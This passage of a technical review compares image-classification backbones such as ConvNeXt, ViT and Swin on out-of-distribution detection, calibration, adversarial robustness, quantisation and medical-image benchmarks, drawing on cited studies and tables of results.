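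Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute the difference to how the layers relate to each other. CLIP's layers contain different information but often agree on the predicted class, so their scores complement one another. In supervised ViTs, connecting the earlier layers to the final classifier gives almost uniform probabilities, which add little information. SigLIP 2 is also trained on captions but didn't match CLIP's gains, so training on captions isn't enough to produce them.

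De la Jara and colleagues got broader improvements in 2026 by measuring how features change from block to block. They compute each class's average path through the network and train a small model to predict an image's next deviation from that path. Unusually large prediction errors suggest an unfamiliar image. They then take the part of this signal that an existing detector's score doesn't already explain and add it to that score.

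The evaluation covered 38 backbones on four ID datasets, for 152 comparisons. Adding the signal to Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 in 131 of them, and the average reduction across all 152 was 4.33 points. Adding it to KNN helped in 127, by an average of 8.75 points. With Mahalanobis++, every CIFAR comparison improved, but only 27 of the 38 ImageNet-1k comparisons did.

The gains still depended on which detector was paired with which backbone. DeiT3-B and the augreg ViT-B both have 12 transformer blocks, yet adding the signal to KNN lowered FPR95 by 20.95 points on DeiT3-B and 10.49 points on the augreg ViT-B. On Swin-B, it made KNN 0.84 points worse but improved a detector that already combined several layers by 3.30 points. On ResNet-50, all four detectors tested improved on every dataset.

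## Does a backbone that withstands altered images also detect unfamiliar ones better?

Papers on vision models use "robust" for several abilities: classifying sketches and blurred photographs correctly (accuracy under covariate shift), giving confidence scores that match how often the model is right (calibration), and resisting small alterations that an attacker computes to cause a mistake (adversarial robustness). None of these requires detecting that an image does not belong to any training class. Confusingly, several large comparisons of backbones also use "OOD" for altered images of familiar classes.

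### Why good calibration doesn't imply good detection

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the test images into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of images in group $b$. If a network is 90% confident on a group of 100 images and gets 80 of them right, that group has a gap of 10 points.

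AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to every score doesn't change the AUROC, because $s(x) > s(x')$ exactly when $g(s(x)) > g(s(x'))$. FPR95 doesn't change either, because $g$ transforms the threshold along with the scores.

In the earlier example with an AUROC of 75%, four ID images have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.58, and two OOD images have 0.90 and 0.50. If the classifier labels three of the four ID images correctly, its average confidence on all four is 0.83, 8 points above its accuracy. Squaring every confidence lowers that average to 0.715, 3.5 points below the accuracy, but the AUROC stays at 75% because the ID image still has the higher score in six of the eight ID-OOD pairs.

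A perfectly calibrated classifier can also be useless for detecting unfamiliar images. Pinto and colleagues describe a test with 70 images of one class and 30 of another. A classifier that always picks the first class with 70% confidence has no calibration error. If it also assigns 70% confidence to unfamiliar images, its AUROC is 50%.

Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Unlike the rescaling described above, it can change which of two images has the higher top probability. With $T = 1$, the logits (2, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.79 and (3, 2, −5) give 0.73. With $T = 4$, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.52. Temperature scaling can therefore help or harm detection, and we can't tell which from the change in ECE.

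Pinto and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy on the same 13 models they had tested on ImageNet-O. The table shows the results for eight of them in percent. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs of familiar objects that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions such as cartoons and origami.

| Backbone | ECE, ImageNet-1k | ECE, ImageNet-A | Accuracy, ImageNet-A | Accuracy, ImageNet-R | Accuracy, sketches |
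|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2.38 | 7.54 | 61.11 | 66.01 | 52.67 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 2.87 | 8.28 | 52.63 | 62.46 | 48.64 |
| Swin-L | 5.50 | 6.19 | 59.52 | 64.24 | 48.87 |
| Swin-B | 8.40 | 8.77 | 49.72 | 59.63 | 45.07 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.81 | 11.99 | 47.08 | 61.54 | 45.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.40 | 22.89 | 24.17 | 43.15 | 18.18 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 9.38 | 29.93 | 30.84 | 47.57 | 35.08 |
| BiT-R50x1 | 3.49 | 42.94 | 10.97 | 39.87 | 27.34 |

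Among the base-size models, ViT-B/16 has the lowest calibration error on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-1k, followed by ConvNeXt-B and then Swin-B. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B/16 has by far the highest calibration error of the three. ConvNeXt-B is best at detecting the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-O, followed by Swin-B and then ViT-B/16. This order matches the calibration ranking on ImageNet-A but not the one on ImageNet-1k.

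The match with ImageNet-A probably comes from accuracy. If a network's confidence falls less than its accuracy as images get harder, its calibration error, the gap between the two, grows. This error therefore tends to be largest in the networks that lose the most accuracy. ViT-B/16 classifies only 24% of ImageNet-A images correctly, half as many as Swin-B.

Pretraining gives a more direct counterexample. With each model's recommended image settings, Swin-B had a calibration error of 5.08% when trained on ImageNet-1k alone and 8.52% when pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Yet its AUROC on ImageNet-O was about 20 points higher with pretraining.

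### Which backbones are most accurate on altered images?

In the table above, ConvNeXt does best on all three sets of altered images. ImageNet-A is a biased test for the BiT models because its creators used a ResNet to select the images. With the recommended image settings, BiT-R152x4's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 30.84% to 58.52%, about level with Swin-L.

Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) reached a similar ranking in *Battle of the Backbones*, from more than 1,500 training runs. To combine results from different tests, they measured how many standard deviations each backbone was above or below the average. For classification under covariate shift, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k came first, ahead of a SwinV2-B and a CLIP ViT-B. The tests included ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, sketches, a newly collected ImageNet test set, and a task in which models trained on computer-generated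 images classified real ones.

Nearly all the backbones in that comparison were no larger than ConvNeXt-B, and Goldblum and colleagues warn that transformers might perform best at larger sizes. The correlation between overall performance and the amount of pretraining data was 0.72 for ViTs and 0.33 for convolutional networks.

In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found no advantage for either family. They collected photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and chairs, that differed from the training images in only one respect: shape, pose, texture, background or weather. They also partly hid some objects by pasting animals, plants and people over them. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 83.9% on ordinary images to 76.1% with unusual poses and 58.5% with partly hidden objects. Swin-T was slightly more accurate on ordinary images but lost about as much accuracy on the others,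 and the differences were within the margin of error over five runs.

That result covers only one small model from each family, and Zhao and colleagues trained both with the same settings, which may not suit Swin. Their more useful finding may be that the type of alteration matters. AugMix, which trains on distorted images, raised ResNet-50's accuracy in unusual weather from 71.5% to 74.5% but barely changed it for unusual poses. Combining alterations also lowered accuracy further, from 65.1% with an unusual background alone to 43.5% with an unusual background and pose.

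Newer studies lean slightly towards transformers, with some exceptions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 models. They compared transformers with convolutional networks of nearly equal size, leaving out convolutional networks proposed before 2020. They measured robustness by dividing accuracy on altered images by accuracy on ordinary ones, so that a generally stronger classifier wouldn't automatically look more robust.

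| Property | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Relative accuracy on corrupted images | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Relative accuracy on other styles, such as sketches | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Calibration error | 0.0048 | 0.0046 |
| Relative accuracy under adversarial attack | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The differences on corrupted images and images in other styles are statistically significant, but those in calibration and under adversarial attack aren't. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they had less control over training for this comparison than for their others.

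Pretraining may explain part of the transformers' lead. In separate groups of models from the same study, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised transformers' relative accuracy on other styles from 0.61 to 0.69 but left convolutional networks at 0.60. But Müller and Hein found that this pretraining improved OOD detection as much for ConvNeXt-B as for ViT-B. It can therefore improve both robustness and OOD detection in transformers, but only OOD detection in convolutional networks.

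*CNS-Bench* (2025) increases each alteration gradually, for example from a photograph to a cartoon. ConvNeXt was more robust than an ordinary ViT of similar size but less robust than DeiT3, a ViT with a newer training recipe, even though ConvNeXt was more accurate on ordinary images. Some failures are reasonable, since networks may start to label images "comic book", an ImageNet-1k class, as the images become more like cartoons.

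DeiT3 and ConvNeXt rank in the opposite order for OOD detection. The pretrained DeiT3-B did much worse than ConvNeXt-B both with Mahalanobis++ and with MSP on NINCO, although these results may come from different checkpoints than those in *CNS-Bench*.

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the weaknesses of transformers, accepts that early claims often came from unfair comparisons. It still reports that ViTs do better on shifted images, and attributes this largely to self-attention, which it says favours shape over texture. This explanation fits poorly with the finding by Pinto and colleagues that both Swins relied on texture more than the smallest BiT did.

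### Detecting the classifier's own mistakes

A user may also want to know which familiar images the network has misclassified. Pinto and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well the network's confidence identifies these mistakes. Images are rejected one at a time, starting with those the network is least confident about, and the ratio shows how quickly the mistakes disappear compared with an ideal order in which all the mistakes are rejected first. The ideal order scores 100%, a random order scores 0%, and a negative score means that the network is more confident when it is wrong.

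On ImageNet-1k, ViT-L/16 scored 76.0%, ConvNeXt-XL 74.4%, ViT-B/16 74.2%, ConvNeXt-B 73.4% and Swin-B 72.0%. The BiT models scored between 67% and 70%. On sketches, ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt-XL were again nearly tied, at 69.8% and 69.3%. Neither family has a clear lead. ViT-B/16 ranked third of 13 at finding its own mistakes but only eighth at detecting ImageNet-O images.

The results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are much less stable. Swin-L scored 56.5% on ImageNet-A with the standard image settings and −10.8% with the recommended ones, although its accuracy changed by less than a point. On ImageNet-R, most models had negative scores, which Pinto and colleagues interpret as severe overconfidence. But ViT-L/16 scored −34.1% there with a calibration error of only 3.1%. These results are hard to reconcile, because when confidence closely matches accuracy in every group of answers, more confident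 answers should be right more often.

### Adversarial robustness under equal training

Most networks fail almost completely under adversarial attack unless their training prepares them for it. Adversarial training looks for the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each training image and then trains the network on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

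The norm $p$ determines how an attacker's changes to an image are limited. With $\ell_\infty$ and $\epsilon = 4/255$, each colour value can change by at most 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms limit the total change instead, so an attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, ran the most careful comparison of ViT and ConvNeXt. They trained both models against $\ell_\infty$ changes only and tested them against changes in all three norms with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They also tried replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few small convolutions (a convolutional stem). The table gives accuracy in percent.

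| Backbone | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 72.6 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |

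The new stem shrinks ConvNeXt-T's lead on the $\ell_\infty$ test from 4.6 points to 1.4. The remaining gap is small relative to the standard error of each accuracy, which is about 0.7 points with 5,000 test images. At base size, the ViT is clearly better against the two kinds of attack not used in its training. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner".

They lacked the computing budget to include Swin, but they list results from another group that trained Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B for 300 epochs each. The two models effectively tied on the $\ell_\infty$ test, with 56.2% for Swin-B and 55.8% for ConvNeXt-B.

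Weak training recipes can exaggerate the differences between backbones. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained ViT-B and Swin-B for only ten epochs. Swin-B led ViT-B by 9.1 points with the basic method. An improved method helped ViT-B much more than Swin-B, which reduced the lead to 4.0 points.

The most recent figures compare networks of different sizes, so they don't establish which architecture is more robust to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L and 49.7% for ViT-B/16, but ConvNeXt-L has more than twice as many parameters. Both ConvNeXt and Swin models were among the 24 highest-ranked on the RobustBench leaderboard in February 2025.

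Studies disagree about how robust ViTs are without adversarial training. Goldblum and colleagues found them more vulnerable than convolutional networks, while *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found ViT the most resistant to large changes. It also found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k made ViT more resistant but Swin less resistant.

The choices that help against attacks differ from those that help OOD detection. Singh and colleagues gained nothing by starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k, whereas this pretraining greatly improves OOD detection. Heavy augmentation, including mixup and CutMix, raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under attack by 4.9 points, but Xiong and colleagues found that these two methods worsen OOD detection with the max logit in ordinary training.

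### What adversarial training does to OOD detection

Adversarial training usually leaves OOD detection about the same or makes it worse. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) tested eight ResNet-50s trained against $\ell_2$ changes of different sizes. Training against small changes had little effect on detection, but training against large ones harmed it considerably. With MSP, the study's error measure was 15.32% worse at $\epsilon = 1$ than for the ordinary network. Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern among their 56 ResNet-50s.

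Detection also seems to depend on the kind of image change a network is trained to withstand. On CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (2020) found that detection was worse in networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes but about normal in those trained against $\ell_2$ changes. A method that trained for both detection and classification did better than either.

Adversarial training also makes networks rely much more on shape. Hesse and colleagues found that it raised the share of decisions based on shape instead of texture from 0.29 to 0.72. The ResNet-50 results suggest that adversarially trained networks still aren't excellent OOD detectors, so relying on shape doesn't seem to be enough for good OOD detection.

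An attacker can also target the detector by altering an unfamiliar image until the detector classifies it as familiar. *HALO* (2025) argues that adversarial training of the classifier is not enough to prevent this. Its example is a two-dimensional problem with two familiar classes and two regions of outliers, spaced so that a perfect solution exists even under attack. It concludes that the network must be trained on attacked outliers as well as attacked familiar images.

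### Detection at lower numerical precision

A network can also change while the images stay the same. Engineers often quantise a model to run it on a small device, storing its numbers with fewer bits. With 4 bits, each number can take only 16 values. Kuang and Wong (2026) quantised small ViT, DeiT and DeiT3 models without retraining them in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*. They varied the precision, compared models with different pretraining, and used MSP as the detector.

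Accuracy fell by at most about 0.2 points at 8 bits and by 12 to 17 points at 4 bits. At 4 bits, detection worsened most in the models pretrained on the larger dataset, which Kuang and Wong call ImageNet-22k. The table gives the drop in AUPR, with OOD images as positives, averaged over five OOD sets.

| Model | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-22k first |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| DeiT3-S | 12.0 | 19.2 |

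For ViT-S, the larger dataset improved detection by 7.6 points at full precision but by only 2.1 points at 4 bits. For DeiT3-S, the model trained only on ImageNet-1k was better by 3.3 points at full precision and by 10.5 points at 4 bits. Kuang and Wong suggest that data augmentation may be a better choice than large-scale pretraining for low-precision models.

The ViT pair is better evidence about pretraining than the DeiT3 pair, because the two DeiT3 models also differ in augmentation and training length. The two ViT models still differ in training time. The drops are in AUPR, so they aren't comparable with differences in AUROC. The study included no convolutional networks, so it can't show whether they would lose less.

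### How well does one property predict another?

Pinto and colleagues ran the same 13 models through every test, so their results allow a rough check. The table gives Spearman correlations with AUROC on ImageNet-O, calculated from those results. For calibration, a positive number means that better-calibrated models tend to be better detectors. The last column leaves out the six BiT models.

| Property | All 13 models | ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin only |
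|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet-1k | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy, ImageNet-A | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, ImageNet-R | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, sketches | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Calibration, ImageNet-1k | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Calibration, ImageNet-A | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Finding its own mistakes, ImageNet-1k | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Accuracy on altered images and accuracy on ordinary images both predict detection well across all 13 models, so a user who already knows a model's ordinary accuracy learns little more about its detection from tests on sketches or cartoons. The correlations also depend heavily on the six BiT models, which do badly on most of these tests, partly because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O both consist of images on which a ResNet-50 made errors. Among the other seven models, none of the correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

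The same change can also affect the two abilities very differently. Fine-tuning ViT-L/16 on 384×384-pixel images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 46.4% to 63.1%, but its AUROC on ImageNet-O only from 90.6% to 92.4%.

Adversarial robustness is a poor predictor even of other kinds of robustness. Across 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy under adversarial attack and relative accuracy on corrupted images or images in other styles. They left out OOD detection because its results depend on the detector as well as the backbone.

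Whether backbones that handle altered images better also detect unfamiliar ones better can depend on the detector. Goldblum and colleagues ranked ConvNeXt-B, SwinV2-B and CLIP in that order on altered images, and Müller and Hein found the same order among similar models with the Mahalanobis++ detector. With the plain Mahalanobis detector on NINCO, however, SwinV2-B falls behind CLIP, and the augreg ViT-B/16 beats all three by more than 17 points.

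Backbones that detect unfamiliar images equally well can differ in other ways. ConvNeXtV2-B and EVA-02-B tied in Müller and Hein's results with Mahalanobis++. Hesse and colleagues found that ConvNeXtV2-B was better calibrated and more resistant to attack, while EVA-02-B kept more of its accuracy on images in other styles. The original ResNet-50 had a slightly lower calibration error than either but is much worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

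## Do the findings hold for small datasets and medical images?

Most of the comparisons so far used ImageNet-1k. Many users have far fewer classes and images, and their images may look nothing like ImageNet's. Tests on small photographs and on microscope images of tissue confirm that suitable pretraining helps and that each backbone needs a matching detector. The ranking of backbones is less consistent.

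### CIFAR-100 with pretrained and untrained networks

Müller and Hein also tested eight classifiers on CIFAR-100. The table gives FPR95 for six of them, averaged over CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (small images from 200 ImageNet classes), MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places.

| Backbone | Pretraining | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-21k | 52.17 | 25.51 | 18.58 |
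| SwinV2-S | ImageNet-1k | 47.28 | 40.10 | 26.01 |
| DeiT3-S | ImageNet-21k | 48.92 | 41.99 | 31.72 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-21k | 60.60 | 52.48 | 42.69 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 80.59 | 79.48 | 72.92 |
| ResNet-34 | none | 76.93 | 76.63 | 74.51 |

The 54-point gap between ViT-S and ResNet-18 is weak evidence about the effect of architecture, because the ResNets were not pretrained. The Swin model was pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, so its place in the table also reflects its pretraining data.

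ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T are a closer match, but the ViT is still 24 points better with Mahalanobis++. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B was 4 points better than ViT-B/16 with the same detector. Fine-tuning may explain part of this reversal. Müller and Hein fine-tuned the ConvNeXt themselves but used ViTs that Google had released. They also fine-tuned DeiT3-S, another ViT, and it is 13 points worse than ViT-S.

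Two findings about detectors carry over from ImageNet. Normalising the features improved the Mahalanobis detector on all eight networks and lowered its average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1%. ASH again failed on most networks without ReLU features, with an FPR95 above 92% on four of the five pretrained models.

### Which detectors lead on small datasets?

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared about 20 detectors on two kinds of model. One was VGG-13, an older convolutional network without skip connections, trained from scratch. The other was a ViT pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which labels CIFAR-100's images with broader categories. Because architecture and pretraining change together, the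 study can't separate their effects.

They measured detection by accepting images in order of confidence, starting with the most confident. Let $F_k$ be the number of failures among the first $k$ of $n$ images. In an OOD test, a failure is an unfamiliar image. The two measures are

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{F_k}{k}, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{F_k}{n}.$$

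AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and the G in AUGRC stands for "generalised". Lower is better for both. Four images are enough to show the difference:

| Order, most confident first | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| correct, correct, failure, failure | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| correct, failure, correct, failure | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| failure, correct, correct, failure | 0.583 | 0.313 |

In each row, one failure moves up one place. AUGRC rises by the same amount each time, but AURC rises more when the failure reaches the top. On a fixed set of images, AUGRC therefore ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC.

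Claros Olivares and Brockmeier grouped the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. For the CIFAR models, the near group contains TinyImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset, the mid group contains SVHN and some scene photographs, and the far group contains Places365 and Textures. These distances may not match how difficult the images are for a classifier. For example, CLIP represents an object's type better than its defects, so it may give a scratched machine part almost the same features as a clean one.

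The ranking then takes three steps:

1. Rank the detectors separately on each combination of training set, training method, OOD set and measure. A Friedman test checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance.
2. Compare every pair of detectors with a Conover test, using Holm's correction because so many comparisons would otherwise produce false positives.
3. Find the largest groups in which no two detectors differ significantly, and report the group at the top.

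This avoids naming a single winner because of a tiny difference. But it uses only ranks, so being in the top group doesn't show how far ahead a detector is.

For finding the classifier's own mistakes, MSP and GEN led on VGG-13, and scores based on the probabilities also led on the ViT. The leaders for OOD detection were different. On VGG-13, energy, max logit and NNGuide did well on near-OOD images. With larger shifts and more classes, two detectors that rely more on geometry became stronger:

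- CTM takes the largest cosine between an image's features and a row of the final layer's weights.
- fDBD averages the distances from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and every other class, and divides by the distance to the mean of the training features.

In a later version of the paper, when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset, the top group contains CTM, fDBD and NNGuide for mid-OOD images and only fDBD for far-OOD images.

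Müller and Hein's results also suggest that energy works better when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, energy had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis++ (39.2% compared with 46.2%). On CIFAR-100, energy had the higher FPR95 (80.2% compared with 72.9%).

On the ViT, the most consistent OOD detectors were GradNorm and a reconstruction error based on kernel PCA. The second method learns the main patterns of variation in the training features and measures how much of a new image's features those patterns can't reproduce. In the later version, the kernel PCA method leads on mid-OOD images for CIFAR-100, and ViM and a related residual score lead on far-OOD images.

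GradNorm's success is surprising, since it did worse than chance on ImageNet with a ViT and a Swin. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also tested versions of each detector that first project the features onto the main directions of the predicted class. This projection helped GradNorm in particular, which may partly explain its success.

They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and combines 50 predictions for each image. The best result with dropout was better than the best without it in one of nine tests on CIFAR-10 and in all nine on TinyImageNet. They attribute this difference to the number of classes. But dropout gave the better result in five of nine tests on each of CIFAR-100 and SuperCIFAR-100, which have the same images but different numbers of classes, so other differences between the datasets may matter more.

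### Neural collapse

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier explain the change in leading detectors through neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the features of a classifier with $K$ classes tend towards a simple arrangement:

- The features of each class gather at one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. The cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$.
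- Each row of the final layer's weights points in the same direction as its class mean.

Real networks only approach this state. To measure the spread within classes, the study uses

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma\,\Sigma_B^{+}\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the shared covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means and $+$ marks a pseudo-inverse. To measure how far the weights $W$ are from the table of centred class means $M$, it scales both to length one and takes their squared distance. This misalignment is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if they are unrelated.

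| ID dataset | Spread, VGG-13 | Spread, ViT | Misalignment, VGG-13 | Misalignment, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0081 | 0.0120 | 0.032 | 1.269 |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 0.0095 | 0.0152 | 0.052 | 1.092 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0079 | 0.0124 | 0.128 | 0.854 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.0021 | 0.0372 | 0.032 | 1.129 |

VGG-13 is closer to collapse than the ViT on every dataset, and the difference in alignment is especially large. The cosine between the two tables, which equals 1 minus half the misalignment, is 0.94 to 0.98 for VGG-13 and 0.37 to 0.57 for the ViT.

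This helps explain why CTM works better on VGG-13. In a fully collapsed network, a familiar image has a cosine of 1 with the weights of its class. With 200 classes, the class directions are almost at right angles, so an image halfway between two of them has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. If the weights don't line up with the class means, as in the ViT, a familiar image can also have a low cosine.

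Feature length could explain why energy and max logit lose their lead on far-OOD images. Both scores depend on it, as does the plain Mahalanobis distance, but CTM does not.

The comparison between datasets is less convincing. The study says that CTM does best on TinyImageNet partly because the spread there is so small. But the original measure divides by $K$ only once. Calculated that way, VGG-13's spread is 0.42 on TinyImageNet and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, which reverses their order. This doesn't affect the comparison between VGG-13 and the ViT on the same dataset.

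It also isn't clear whether the ViT's weaker collapse comes from its architecture or its pretraining. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that a network pretrained on dogs, foxes and wolves, and then fine-tuned on a set that includes only dogs, may extend its "dog" region to cover foxes and wolves. They also cite a study that found weaker collapse in transformers trained from scratch, which points to the architecture.

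### Unfamiliar tissue in pathology images

*Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the architecture. The benchmark uses two public sets of stained tissue images: BreakHis, with eight types of breast tumour, and NCT-CRC, with nine types of colorectal tissue. The researchers left two classes at a time out of training for BreakHis and three for NCT-CRC, and used images from those classes as the OOD data. They rotated the choice so that every class was left out once, and ran ten random seeds for each split.

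They pretrained all four backbones in the same way, on about 272,000 labelled image patches covering 32 types of cancer. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Backbone | BreakHis, MSP | BreakHis, ViM | NCT-CRC, MSP | NCT-CRC, Mahalanobis | NCT-CRC, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 78.38 | 85.13 | 86.20 | 92.76 | 92.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.20 | 82.13 | 85.64 | 92.08 | 92.69 |
| Swin-T | 74.75 | 87.05 | 82.07 | 91.45 | 91.95 |
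| ResNet-50 | 76.25 | 83.33 | 82.51 | 78.08 | 82.68 |

The ImageNet finding that modern convolutional networks can match transformers also holds on these datasets. ConvNeXt-S had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and single-network detector. Many of its leads are small, though, and the backbones differ in size, so these results aren't good evidence that ConvNeXt is better than ViT or Swin.

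ResNet-50 never ranks first, but how far it trails depends on the detector. On NCT-CRC, it is 3.7 points behind ConvNeXt-S with MSP and 14.7 points behind with the Mahalanobis detector. On BreakHis, it beats the ViT when both use ViM, and Swin-T when both use MSP. Since all four networks had the same pretraining data, ResNet-50's large deficit on NCT-CRC must have some other cause, such as its architecture, its size or how well the shared training settings suited it.

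Accuracy is again a poor way to choose between strong backbones for out-of-distribution detection. On NCT-CRC, ViT-B/16 was more accurate than ConvNeXt-S (96.79% vs. 96.04%), but ConvNeXt-S was better at detection with eight of the nine detectors.

Oh and colleagues also simulated problems such as blur, colour changes and scanning artefacts. They used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well each detector found the images the classifier got wrong. With MSP as the detector on the NCT-CRC dataset, ConvNeXt-S scored 63.5%, ViT-B/16 61.4%, Swin-T 54.4% and ResNet-50 49.3%.

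ViM did much worse at this task, scoring only 40.9% on ConvNeXt-S, although it was the best detector of unfamiliar tissue on the same network. This matches the CIFAR results, where probability-based scores were best at finding mistakes but other scores were often better at finding unfamiliar images. A laboratory that needs to catch both may therefore need two detectors. Oh and colleagues found that combining ViM and MSP worked about as well as an ensemble of four networks, or better, with much less computation.

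### ImageNet or pathology pretraining?

The same benchmark tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 with different pretraining. The table gives accuracy on familiar tissue and ViM's AUROC. SwAV was pretrained on 19 million unlabelled pathology patches, and BiomedCLIP on 15 million captioned images from medical papers.

| Backbone | Pretraining | BreakHis accuracy | BreakHis AUROC | NCT-CRC accuracy | NCT-CRC AUROC |
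|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 73.3 | 62.3 | 78.9 | 64.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 43.8 | 48.6 | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 96.6 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-50 | labelled pathology | 94.0 | 83.3 | 95.4 | 82.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 43.3 | 60.5 | 76.9 | 70.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 95.1 | 79.0 | 97.2 | 87.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | BiomedCLIP | 95.5 | 80.8 | 96.5 | 83.4 |
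| ViT-B/16 | labelled pathology | 96.2 | 82.1 | 96.8 | 92.7 |

Pretraining usually helps a great deal, as it does on ImageNet. The exception is the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which did worse on BreakHis than one trained from scratch. The pretrained model's accuracy of 43.8% suggests that fine-tuning failed with these settings, so the result may be weak evidence about how useful ImageNet features are for tissue images.

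The benchmark labels both sets of ImageNet weights "IN1K", but the ViTs were first pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The two ImageNet rows therefore differ in pretraining data as well as architecture.

Pretraining on pathology images isn't always better than pretraining on general images. On NCT-CRC, the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k beat BiomedCLIP by 3.9 points and QuiltNet, which learned from a million captioned images of stained tissue, by 5 points. Even so, Oh and colleagues recommend pathology pretraining as the safer option when it is available.

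The ViT had its best AUROC on both datasets with the small labelled pathology set. This fits the evidence from ImageNet that labels can matter more than the number of images, but ResNet-50 did better with SwAV's much larger unlabelled set. The labelled set may also have included some of the tissue that counts as unfamiliar in the test, because it came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which covers breast and colorectal cancers.

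### Other medical images

Results for detectors vary between medical fields too. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier describe a 2023 study of skin images, chest X-rays, microscope images and lung scans in which no advanced score consistently beat MSP at finding mistakes. They also describe *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), which tested 24 detectors on tissue slides, endoscopy images and MRI scans. Feature-based detectors generally beat probability-based ones, as in the pathology benchmark. But ViM, the best detector in the plankton study and usually the best for unfamiliar tissue, gave inconsistent results across these datasets.
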